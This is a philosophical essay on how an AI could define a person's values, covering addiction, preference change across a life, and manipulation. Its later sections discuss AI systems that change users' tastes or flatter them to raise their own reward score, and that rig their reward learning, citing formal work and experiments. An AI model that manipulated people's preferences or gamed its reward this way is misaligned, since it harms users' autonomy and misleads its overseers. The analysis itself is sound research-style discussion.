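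AI agents that act for people could make the same mistake. In *Whose Ally Is Your Agent*, Schrage (2026) argues that an agent that books a meeting on its user's impulse sides with her impulsive self against her strategic self, in a conflict she may not know about. Schrage is arguing about how to govern such agents and doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Nicotine and the agency measure

Addiction is a hard case for Kosoy's agency measure because addicts are often good at getting what they are addicted to. A smoker may always have a spare packet and know which petrol station is open at midnight, and a much simpler policy wouldn't keep her as well supplied. She often lapses in her efforts to stay healthy, and that goal is no shorter to describe than "obtain nicotine", so obtaining nicotine scores higher as her goal.

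Kosoy could reply that an addicted person's policy, in the sense used in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, includes much more than what the person buys. It would also include the person's attempts to quit, regrets, and anything else in their deliberation that the agent detector treats as part of the policy.

That is an advantage over a definition that uses only shopping receipts, but more evidence of the same kind may not be enough. Becker and Murphy's theory also accounts for attempts to quit, since it implies that rational people end strong addictions abruptly and that stress can start them again. In the earlier example with invented scores, the goal of both smoking and paying for stop-smoking programmes scored highest, at 880. Suppose that a utility function in Becker and Murphy's style takes 100 bits to describe, and that the shortest policy that does as well takes 990, because nearly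 all of her quitting and relapsing now counts as skilful. It would score 890. The agency measure gives high scores to goals that the whole policy serves well, so rational addiction will tend to score higher than an explanation that treats some of the behaviour as a malfunction. Her deliberation may not change this, since it includes working out where to buy the next packet.

Her responses to some hypothetical situations would distinguish the theories much better than her actual behavior does. For example, she could be offered a pill that stops cues from triggering her smoking but leaves the pleasure intact. If she smokes because of cues, she would gladly take it on a calm evening, but if she is carrying out a rational plan, she would have little reason to. COSI works from her whole policy, which in principle includes her response to this offer.

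But because the agency measure relies on expected utility, her response to the pill will barely affect any goal's score if she thinks such a pill is very unlikely to exist. A designer could give revealing cases like this more weight, but deciding which cases are revealing requires a normative assumption about which of her choices to trust.

### The willing addict

A designer might have the AI discount any desire that comes from addiction. That would be a mistake for some people. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compares addicts who have the same craving but different attitudes to it. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes this desire didn't move him to act. A willing addict is happy to have the craving and would try to restore it if it began to fade.

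Suppose the smoker's grandmother is ninety and also smokes twenty cigarettes a day. She knows the risks, looks forward to each cigarette and doesn't want to stop. Becker and Murphy note that old people have less reason to worry about distant consequences, because they have fewer years left. Her purchases look the same as her granddaughter's, but an AI that hid her cigarettes would frustrate one of her clearest desires.

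Smokers who are content to smoke are probably a minority. Gruber and Mullainathan cite a finding that eight in ten American smokers say they want to quit. An AI that assumed every smoker wants to quit would usually be right, but it would be wrong about many of the other two in ten, and the error would be hard to detect if the AI interpreted their contentment as a symptom of addiction.

A definition that excluded every desire strengthened by habit or triggered by a cue would also leave out much of what people love. Under Becker and Murphy's definition, people can be addicted to music, jogging, religion or other people, since each can become more valuable with past experience. Cues trigger harmless desires too, as when the smell of a bakery makes someone want bread.

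Bernheim and Rangel avoid part of this problem by claiming only that addicts' use is *frequently* a mistake, but they still need a way to tell when it isn't. Frankfurt's distinction suggests looking at what people do about the craving itself. If offered a treatment that would remove it painlessly, the smoker might accept and her grandmother might refuse. The timing of the offer matters, however, because the smoker might also refuse if the AI asked her while she stood in front of the kiosk.

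## Whose preferences count when a person changes?

The smoker's craving at the kiosk passes by evening, and she can then judge it calmly. Other changes take decades, and by the end the person no longer holds her old view. A definition that assigns a person one utility function for life has to account for both kinds of change.

### How much people expect to change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, found that adults of all ages thought they had changed a lot in the past ten years and would change much less in the next ten. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them through the website of a French television show. Each participant described themselves as they were now and either as they expected to be in ten years or as they had been ten years earlier. The researchers compared, for example, 30-year-olds looking ahead with 40-year-olds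 looking back, since both groups were describing the same decade of life. Those looking ahead predicted less change than those looking back reported. This was true of personality, of values such as success and security, and of favourites such as food, music and best friends.

The people looking back might have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check, Quoidbach and colleagues used data on 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about nine years apart. The agreement between the two sets of results was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. The equivalent figure was 0.51 for the change that the study's own participants remembered and 0.65 for the change they predicted. Participants therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little, although the Americans had taken a different test.

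The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected that predicting someone's future score is different from predicting how much they will change. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) illustrates this with a man who scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and thinks he will end up at either 35 or 65. His best single guess is 50, which looks like a prediction of no change, although he expects to move by 15 points.

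The questions about favourites have a similar weakness. Someone who gives each of five favourites a 40% chance of changing expects two of them to change, but may still answer "the same" five times. Participants answered on a four-point scale from certainly the same to certainly different, which the researchers reduced to two categories. On the original scale, the effect was only about a third as large. But Ellenberg's objection doesn't explain why 1,163 people showed the same gap when asked simply how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person".

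In the best-known result, people said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago now. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, replies that fans of the older band may have disliked its later albums or already seen it many times. Jarrett's main complaint is that the researchers didn't follow anyone over time.

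*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) compared how much 358 young adults expected to change with how much they did change, over a year or four months. Participants changed considerably more than they had predicted, mostly because they hadn't expected to get worse in any way. However, people's answers to a questionnaire vary from day to day even if they stay the same, and this method counts that variation as change. The only measure that didn't fit the pattern was a ten-item personality test, which was more reliable than the five-item test that did fit it.

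Whether people appear to underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change depends on the method of analysis. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, report that 36% of 2,390 American adults expected too little change over the following decade, 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, used data from the same survey to argue that people systematically underestimate change. They can both be right, because a badly mistaken minority could produce the difference between the average change, 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average predicted change, 0.82 points.

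The illusion may also be partly cultural. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, found that British students remembered more past change in their values than they expected in the future, while Chinese students in Macau remembered and expected about the same amount.

There is less doubt that people change. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime, and personality came near the bottom. But in eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people, average personality changed at least as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem did.

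Personality isn't the same as preference, and there is less evidence about preferences. But many people probably underestimate how much their preferences will change, though by less than the 2013 figures suggest. If an AI asked the smoker at 25 what she would want at 45, it should expect her answer to be too close to what she wants at 25.

### The Russian nobleman

A perfect forecast of her later preferences still wouldn't tell the AI whether to act on them. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He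 tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

Parfit thinks she could reasonably refuse, out of loyalty to the young man she married. In his view, being the same person over time consists of connections such as memory, intention and character, which can be strong or weak. When they become weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, much as historians divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union.

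Parfit contrasts this with a case where the smoker makes her sister promise never to give her cigarettes. Her sister can refuse the smoker's later pleas without regarding her as a different person, because addiction clouds judgement. The older Russian understands what he is asking for and has no craving that a pill could remove, so a definition can't exclude his request as a lapse in judgement.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit's principles also work against the young man. If one self can't make promises on behalf of another, the young man had no right to sign away land that his later self would inherit. His wife has aged too, so she may no longer be bound by her promise. And the older man still has many of his earlier memories and character traits, which should give him some right to release her from it.

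Dividing a life into selves therefore gives the older man a claim as well as the younger one. The signed document is excellent evidence of what the nobleman wanted when he was young. It is better evidence than most commitment contracts because he foresaw the exact change it was meant to guard against. But it can't show that an AI should still act on what he wanted then.

### Choices that change the chooser

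The nobleman feared a change that might happen to him. People also bring such changes on themselves, for instance by having children.

Suppose the smoker's sister is thirty and deciding whether to have a child. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that she can't make this decision rationally if she bases it on what she thinks parenthood would be like for her. Paul compares her to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has lived in a black-and-white room all her life. Mary knows all the science of colour but doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't say how much she would value seeing it. Paul thinks the sister can't put a value on having her own child either, and that looking after other people's children wouldn't help enough. The usual rules for choosing under ignorance don't solve the problem. One rule recommends the option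 with the least bad worst outcome, but to use it she would need to know how bad the worst outcome is.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. In their example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience that they can't describe, which is reason enough to look. Paul answers that someone who relies on other people's reports isn't choosing based on what the experience will be like, or deciding for herself how much it is worth. That may matter a great deal to how the sister wants to make up her mind, but it matters less to a definition of her utility function, which only has to include the right value for parenthood, whatever reliable source it comes from.

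Paul's other point, that parenthood may also replace the sister's core preferences, is harder to answer. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, describes the two effects as a change in what someone knows and a change in what she values. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the change in knowledge with durian, a strong-smelling fruit. A woman who tastes it for the first time learns whether she likes it, but she can go on wanting food that tastes good to her, as she always did.

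A definition can treat her ignorance of durian as missing information, which an AI could supply by comparing her with thousands of similar people. Better information wouldn't resolve a change of values. Suppose the sister sees a perfectly accurate forecast of both lives and learns that as a mother she would be delighted with her choice. She may still not want to become a woman who is delighted by that. The forecast would show the AI how both women would feel, but it wouldn't determine which of them the AI should please.

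### Weighing one self against another

Suppose the sister currently rates parenthood 4 and childlessness 10. If she has a child, she will come to rate parenthood 10. If she doesn't, she will later have some regrets and rate childlessness 8.

The simplest answer is to let her present self decide, so she should remain childless. This respects her as the person who has to choose, but it makes the result depend on when she chooses. An AI that consulted her five years later might find that her preferences had changed. Kosoy's protocol, computational superimitation (COSI), also depends on timing, because it uses the person's policy from before the AI began to influence her. If she is a socialist at twenty and a landowner at forty, the age at which she switches the AI on may determine which preferences it serves for the rest of her life.

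Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose as if she were making a decision for a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that each self has its own value function, and she maximises a weighted combination of them. If we leave out her past selves and write w for the weight of her present self, the two options are worth:

parenthood = 4w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 6w

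childlessness = 10w + 8(1 − w) = 8 + 2w

Parenthood wins only if w is below 0.25. With equal weights it loses by 7 to 9.

Pettigrew's approach can also handle uncertainty about how she will change. If there is an 80% chance that as a mother she would rate parenthood 10 and a 20% chance that she would rate it 2, her expected later rating is 8.4. Parenthood then wins only if w is below 0.0625, which would give her present preferences almost no weight.

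So the answer depends heavily on how we choose the weight. One option is to count every year of her life equally. If she has fifty years left, this year's self gets a weight of about 0.02, and she should have the child. But this rule favours almost any lasting change that leaves a person content, including the Russian's comfortable middle age, and it would reward an AI for making her easier to please. Another option is to weight a later self by how strongly it is connected to the present one, in Parfit's sense. The more parenthood would change her, the less her opinion as a mother would count.

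There is also a risk of counting the mother's happiness twice. If the sister cares now about whether she will be happy later, her rating of 4 already takes that happiness into account.

A more basic problem is that the numbers may not be comparable. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not fix the zero or the unit of each utility function. Suppose we add 3 to every number on the mother's scale. Her preferences stay the same, but parenthood now scores 13 on her scale and wins whenever w is below about 0.45. Pettigrew proposes matching intervals on the two scales. For example, the sister might assume that the difference between a healthy week and a week of flu will matter as much to her when she is a mother as it does now. Matching one difference fixes the unit but not the zero, and the zero matters here because the mother will exist only if the sister has the child. The sister would also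 have to assume that some outcome is exactly as good for the mother as it is for her now, but parenthood might change how she feels about everything, even flu.

Paul raised this difficulty against Pettigrew in 2022, citing research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare. She also objected that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as other people. The sister will herself be the mother, so she isn't dividing benefits between herself and a stranger.

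R. A. Briggs proposes giving priority to the preferences a person actually has at some point in her life over those she would have had in other circumstances, without favouring the present over the future. If a woman deciding whether to have a child chooses not to, this rule excludes the preferences she would have had as a mother. But whether she ever has those preferences depends on the choice she is trying to make, so the rule may support whichever option she picks.

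Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 2006 that big decisions of this kind aren't subject to the ordinary standards of rational choice. She called making one *opting*, which means knowingly taking an irrevocable step that will transform one's future self. No single set of preferences applies both before and after such a step. On this view, a definition shouldn't return an answer for the sister, and the AI should leave the decision to her. That seems the safest policy when she is asking herself the question, but the AI can't avoid every related choice. If it plans her finances, for example, it has to decide whether to save for a larger flat, and if it does nothing until she is fifty, it will have helped settle the matter.

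### Aspiration

These answers treat a person's values as changing all at once. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people often acquire values gradually and through effort, a process she calls aspiration. For example, a man who finds classical music dull might sign up for a course because he suspects he is missing something. He doesn't yet value the music as he hopes to, so he can't fully explain why the effort is worthwhile. His reasons are provisional, and he expects to understand them better as he goes along.

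Callard's account makes the sister's decision less mysterious. She may spend years looking after her friends' children and gradually come to care about the things that parents care about. By the time she tries for a baby, she already has some of the preferences she will have as a mother.

This case also exposes a weakness in methods that infer utility from behaviour. The man dozes through concerts and perks up when the radio plays pop songs. An AI that learned his tastes from these reactions would stop buying him concert tickets, which would help him keep the tastes he is trying to change.

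Suppose a man wants to come to love classical music. His present utility function could include a term for his future values, such as a high score for histories in which he comes to love it. This works if he knows what he is aiming for. But part of what he wants is whatever experienced listeners hear in the music, which he can't yet describe, so his later self would have to fill in the details.

Bad habits can begin in the same way. A teenager might cough through her first cigarettes and persist because she wants to be the sort of person who smokes. She too is working towards a preference she doesn't yet have. Her efforts look much like the man's, so if the AI should help him with his concerts but not her with her cigarettes, the reason has to be a view about which preferences are worth acquiring, or what the two would think after reflection.

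### Growth, learning or error

Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the reward function stays the same. If a person's preferences change during the period of observation, the method still fits one reward function to their behavior from before and after the change. Suppose the sister does have a child. Beforehand, she went out on 90% of her free evenings, and afterwards she goes out on 10%. With a Boltzmann planner and a noise parameter of 1, the data from the first period imply that going out is worth 2.2 more to her than staying in, and the data from the second imply that it is worth 2.2 less. If the observer pools equal amounts of data from the two periods, she went out half the time, so the method infers that she values going out and staying in equally, which wasn't true in either period.

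If the observer watched for fifteen years before the birth and five years after it, they would see her go out on 70% of evenings overall and infer a difference of 0.85 in favour of going out. This figure roughly averages her preferences before and after the birth, weighted by how long the observer happened to watch each period. The exact weighted average of the two differences would be 1.1.

The designer can avoid this by including in each state whether she has a child. A single reward function can then fit both periods by giving a high reward for going out when she has no child and for staying in when she has one. On this description, only her circumstances changed, not her utility function. Similarly, in Becker and Murphy's model of addiction, a smoker's taste for cigarettes grows while her underlying utility function stays the same.

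But the method still has to learn how good motherhood is overall. Adding 5 to every reward she receives as a mother would not change anything she does as a mother. It would affect only her decision whether to become one, which she makes while childless. So IRL would learn the overall value of motherhood from her earlier self alone, and would in effect adopt the rule that the present self decides.

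Kosoy's approach starts with more information. The sister runs the same program when she goes out at thirty and when she stays in at thirty-five, so her policy at thirty already includes what she would do as a mother, along with all her other dispositions to change. But if she thinks she is very unlikely to have a child, her behaviour as a mother will hardly affect any goal's score on the agency measure, as with the smoker's response to the hypothetical pill.

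A definition that works from the whole program still has to say what kind of change this is. Suppose that motherhood makes the sister care much less about her career. There are at least three ways to interpret this:

- It is part of her utility function. She has always valued a career in a life without children and her child in a life with one.
- She has learned something. She always wanted to feel needed, pursued a career for that reason, and has now discovered that a child meets the need better.
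- It is an error. Paul mentions exhaustion and large hormonal changes in new parents, and these might have distorted her judgement.

The interpretations lead to different advice at thirty. If the change would come from learning something, the AI should tell her now that a child would give her more of what she wants. If the change would be an error, the AI should ignore how contented she would be as a mother. If the change is part of her utility function, the advice depends on how that function ranks the two lives, which is the question she started with.

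In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy suggests that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. We can use this to distinguish learning from other changes in the Russian by asking whether any fact would have led the young socialist to keep the land. If he later finds out that his estate is so deep in debt that owning it would ruin the peasants, his younger self would also have wanted him to revoke the document, so he has learned something. If he has only grown fond of his comforts, no such fact exists, and his values have changed.

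The test requires knowing his earlier utility function, and if we have enough freedom in choosing that function, we can describe almost any change as learning. If the young man "really" wanted a good life and only thought that socialism would provide it, then his later love of comfort counts as learning. The agency measure would tend to favour such descriptions if one vague goal took fewer bits to specify than two precise ones and explained his behaviour nearly as well.

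We could at least imagine telling the young Russian about the debts and seeing whether he changed his mind. For the sister, the relevant fact may be what it is like to love her own child. If Paul is right, she can learn this only by having one, and she can't try it out first. Kosoy calls irreversible steps like this traps. If one action leads permanently to a good state and another permanently to a bad one, and the agent doesn't know which is which, no method of learning can guarantee a good result. Having the child may also change the sister's values. When she says afterward that she now knows better, she could be reporting a discovery or expressing a new preference, and we can no longer ask her earlier self, who could have told the difference.

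## Can a definition tell a person's own values from ones produced by manipulation?

The smoker's sister would change her own values by having a child. An AI could also change someone's values, and it has an incentive to do so if its score depends on how satisfied she is. It can raise its score by giving her tastes that are easier to satisfy.

### Changing the person to raise the score

Suppose the smoker gets an AI assistant that plans her evenings. Without it she would stay at home with a book. The assistant can arrange for her to see friends, or it can keep her company itself. She wouldn't enjoy the first evening with the AI, but it is so attentive that by the next day she would prefer its company to other people's, and she would never change back. She rates the evenings as follows:

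| | With friends | With the AI | With a book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present taste | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Changed taste | 2 | 9 | 4 |

Ten evenings with friends are worth 50 by her present taste. Ten evenings with the AI are worth 10 by her present taste and 90 by her later taste. If we score each evening with the AI by the taste she has at the time, the total is 1 + 9 × 9 = 82.

To describe cases like this, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process used in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They add a set of cognitive states, θ, which cover anything that affects how a person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function

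T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that the AI's action a will lead to a new state of the world s′ and a new cognitive state θ′. One action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it. If no policy is best by the standard of every cognitive state she could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

They compare eight objectives that a designer could give the AI. The table applies them to the smoker, assuming her taste would stay the same without the AI.

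| Objective | How it scores an evening | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her taste that evening | Changes her taste |
| Final reward | By the taste she ends up with | Changes her taste |
| Initial reward | By the taste she started with | Arranges evenings with friends |
| Natural shifts reward | By the taste she would have had that evening without the AI | Arranges evenings with friends |
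| Constrained real-time reward | By her taste that evening, but the AI must not alter how her taste develops | Arranges evenings with friends |
| Myopic reward | By her taste that evening, ignoring all later evenings | Arranges evenings with friends |
| Privileged reward | By one taste that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | By every taste she could have, none of which may do worse than without the AI | Nothing |

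The last result may be surprising, since she now prefers seeing friends to staying in with a book. But the woman she could become would prefer the book, and ParetoUD gives that future woman a veto even if she never exists. No mixture of evenings with friends and evenings with the AI satisfies both tastes either.

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that plan ahead come closest to maximising real-time reward, because users click according to their current tastes. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to maximising final reward, because people rate a reply after reading it. A chatbot can therefore learn to win them over with flattery.

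Under real-time reward, changing the smoker's taste gives a higher total by the third evening, 19 instead of 15. Carroll and colleagues proved more generally that an AI that plans far enough ahead will permanently change someone's reward function, however much reward it loses at first, if the change allows a higher average reward than the AI could achieve without it. Planning less far ahead removes this incentive but can create others. If the AI could make the first evening worth 6, an AI that considered only that evening would choose it over an evening with friends and change her taste without planning to.

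Initial reward can lock in whatever preferences a person has when the AI first meets them, though it seems the safest choice. An AI that first met the smoker after she had come to prefer its company would try to preserve that preference. Initial reward can also lead an AI to push people into changes they will regret. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. Under initial reward, the AI should encourage him to become a poet and keep him from quitting, however miserable he is.

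If the example involved a choir instead of the AI's company, the smoker would dislike the first rehearsal and then come to love singing. The numbers would be the same, but many people would want the AI to encourage the change. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling their own examples, and conclude that the formal structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right objective. They assume that the AI already knows every reward function and how each one changes, so better inference wouldn't resolve the difficulty.

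One could reply that the numbers leave out how the smoker feels about the way her preferences change. She may object to being won over by a machine but not by a choir. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express preferences about preference changes. Adding them would help if she already has such preferences, but the AI could then gain by changing those too.

### Do AI systems change what people want?

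Most experiments on AI influence measure beliefs or opinions. Three from 2026 come closer to measuring what people want.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral topics. On a nine-point scale, ratings that the first chatbot tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 immediately afterwards (Cohen's d = 1.58) and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings that it tried to lower went from 7.5 to 7.1 (d = 0.74) and were 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts discussed with the second chatbot hardly changed.

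The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings also tend to drift by chance. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out chance drift as the explanation for the change in ratings. The control ratings are little help in checking this because they averaged 5.4, already near the middle. A person can also judge nepotism more harshly without wanting anything different for her own life.

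Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured people's priorities among values such as achievement, security and concern for others. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Three quarters of them first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Those who chatted gave personal interests more priority than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations depending on the model. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. The chats took a few minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time on the dilemma could explain some of the effect.

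The closest parallel to the smoker's evenings is an experiment on emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. In the main analysis of 944 people, only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, whether or not they had initially wanted it. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

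These people may have learned that an AI was a better listener than they had expected, or they may have come to want something different. Shi and colleagues measured which partner people would choose, and those choices fit either explanation. An AI that treated the new choices as better information about what people want would be right in the first case, but in the second it would be rewarding itself for changing what they want.

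The experiments show that an AI told to change people's moral judgements can do so for at least two weeks, and that ordinary use can change which partner people choose. They don't show a lasting change in anyone's underlying values, though none lasted long enough to rule one out.

### Learning that the AI cannot influence

One defence is to make the AI's target a fact it cannot change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that learns a reward function while acting on it. Its example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if banking is the right career, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the answer by deciding whom to ask, and it asks the mother because her answer leads to the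 higher reward.

The child would ask the mother even if doing so lowered the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child would still expect a reward of 9 from asking her and only 1 from asking the father, yet asking her is the worse action by the standard of either career.

Armstrong and colleagues propose two conditions to prevent this. A learning process is *unriggable* if the AI's policy makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to learn. Write e(h) for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by how probable each one is after a history h. The sum

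Σ P(h | π) e(h)

must then be the same for every policy π. The child's process fails because the sum is the banker's reward function if it asks the mother and the doctor's if it asks the father.

This condition is not quite enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent will be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still choose to be rewarded for losing, because losing is easier.

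The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, which means that the right reward function depends only on which environment μ the AI is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The AI's actions can affect how much it learns about its environment, but not which environment it started in. The child's process meets this condition if both parents are certain to agree, because asking either one only reveals a fact already settled.

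Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an AI to maximise whatever reward function a note in an envelope will describe in an hour's time. The AI could forge the note. If the instruction instead refers to what the note would have said had nobody switched the AI on, forging it achieves nothing. For the smoker, the target could be the taste she would have had next month without the assistant. In a small simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided asking them and pursued the banker's money. It scored −0.1 by the correct standard, while the version with the counterfactual target scored 0.9.

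But people can't easily correct such an AI. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if humans can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Suppose the smoker complains next month that the assistant has misunderstood her. Her complaint could still count as evidence of what she would have wanted without the assistant, but the assistant would have to judge how much it had influenced the complaint.

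### Using only the user's past

Kosoy's protocol, computational superimitation (COSI), meets the uninfluenceability condition by using only the user's policy from before the AI began to affect them. In the smoker's case, nothing the assistant does tonight can change what her policy was yesterday. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents this as removing any perverse incentive to modify the user.

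The incentive could still return through the utility function itself. So far the smoker has always preferred her friends. That behaviour fits two goals, seeing her friends and enjoying her evenings by whatever taste she has at the time. An AI that pursues the first goal will arrange ten evenings with friends, while one that pursues the second will change her taste and score 82. If she would refuse an offer to have her tastes changed, her policy contains evidence against the second goal. But if she thinks such an offer very unlikely, her refusal will barely affect either goal's score on the agency measure, as with the pill that blocks cues.

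The rule also accepts every influence on her from before the cut-off. If she took up smoking at fifteen because advertisements made it look independent and grown-up, COSI treats the resulting desire as hers, along with whatever a recommender system has taught her to like over the past ten years. If she replaces her assistant every two years, the tastes she got from one assistant will count as hers when the next one starts up, unless the protocol treats the two assistants as a single AI. Kosoy designed the rule to stop an AI from benefiting from its own influence, not to filter out influence from other sources.

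It may also ignore good changes in what a person wants. Changes that come from learning a fact are no problem. If the smoker has always wanted to avoid causing pain and later learns that lobsters feel it, her earlier utility function already favours not eating them. But suppose a friend introduces her to choral singing, and she comes to love it for its own sake, with no influence from the AI. Her earlier function may give singing no value, in which case the AI would keep acting as if she didn't care about it.

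A person might want an AI to follow her later values, as long as nobody manipulated her into them. Her utility function could include this wish, but the AI would need to know what counts as manipulation.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to ask why satisfying people's wants should be a measure of justice if those wants have shrunk to fit what is available. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Elster distinguished them from the desires of someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, because the fox changes its mind without noticing.

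Suppose the smoker's mother grew up in a family that sent only its sons to university, and she says she never wanted to go. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have used cases like this to argue that satisfied desires are a poor measure of how well deprived people are doing. Donald Bruckner defended such "adaptive preferences" in 2009, arguing that many are rational and that people constantly adjust their aims to what is possible. He would separate good adjustments from bad ones by whether the person endorses them. Other critics worry that calling preferences adaptive lets outsiders dismiss what poor or disabled people say they want.

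A definition that works from the mother's whole policy can detect some of these cases. If someone offered her a free place at university now and she took it, that would show that her lack of interest had depended on not having a place. An IRL program that had only watched her at home would miss this. But she might refuse the offer, and so would her neighbour, who had every opportunity to study and preferred to become a carpenter. Their policies towards university could be identical even if the mother gave up an ambition at twelve and the neighbour never had it.

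A person's own values and ones produced by manipulation have different histories. COSI's hypotheses describe the whole universe, including the past, so in principle the AI could look at what the mother wanted as a girl, or work out what she would have wanted if she had grown up in a family that educated its daughters. However, a girl from that family might also have had a different religion and different friends. Her values would also come from her upbringing, so calling them the mother's *real* values would require a reason to prefer one upbringing to the other.

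*Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholars who don't take people's preferences at face value, because unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and obedience. It also points out that societies shape preferences on purpose, for example by teaching children fairness and tolerance, and regard this as a duty. So asking whether a value came from outside the person isn't enough to tell whether it is their own.

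### Persuasion, education and manipulation

A common view is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, while persuasion engages it. We could partly test for this using the person's policy, which includes how they would respond to different versions of the same conversation. Suppose the assistant tells the smoker that her friends are busy, and she stays in. The claim mattered to her decision if she would have gone out on learning that her friends were free, but not if she would have stayed in anyway because the assistant had flattered her.

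Someone still has to specify which features of a conversation count as reasons. Warmth is a good reason to spend an evening with a friend, but it might be a bad reason to spend one with software designed to be warm. The test would also classify a lot of ordinary education as manipulation, since children learn to share through habit and praise long before they can follow an argument for it.

Hidden intent is harder to find in her policy, because it is a fact about whoever is influencing her. Her policy shows only how she would react if she knew about it. Researchers can test that reaction by announcing the intent. In one condition of *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds. But disclosure may offer little protection. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings did not weaken a biased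 writing assistant's effect on people's attitudes.

Influence also doesn't require intent. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had instructions not to recommend anything, and people's priorities still changed. Participants in Teng and colleagues' study found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing or likeable than the neutral one, and the researchers conclude from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. That evidence is indirect, since a person can notice an attempt to persuade her and still like the chatbot.

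Asking whether she later endorses the change fails for a simpler reason. Once the smoker prefers the AI's company, she will be glad that it changed her, and more thorough manipulation will make her approval more sincere. Requiring her approval in advance would protect her from the AI but could also stop her from joining the choir. Asking what she would endorse after careful reflection might work better than either, but somebody would have to decide whether the reflection starts from her present taste or her changed one.

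### Overriding as regret

Armstrong and Mindermann propose a criterion that uses only a planner, a reward function and a policy. The policy includes what the person would do if someone drugged or deceived her. They say an AI *overrides* her reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own policy does very badly by that function. An informative advertisement helps her get what she wants, while a manipulative one leads her to act against it. If the smoker's reward function is her present taste, spending ten evenings with the AI gives her a reward of 10 when she could have had 50, so the regret is 40 and the AI has overridden her reward function.

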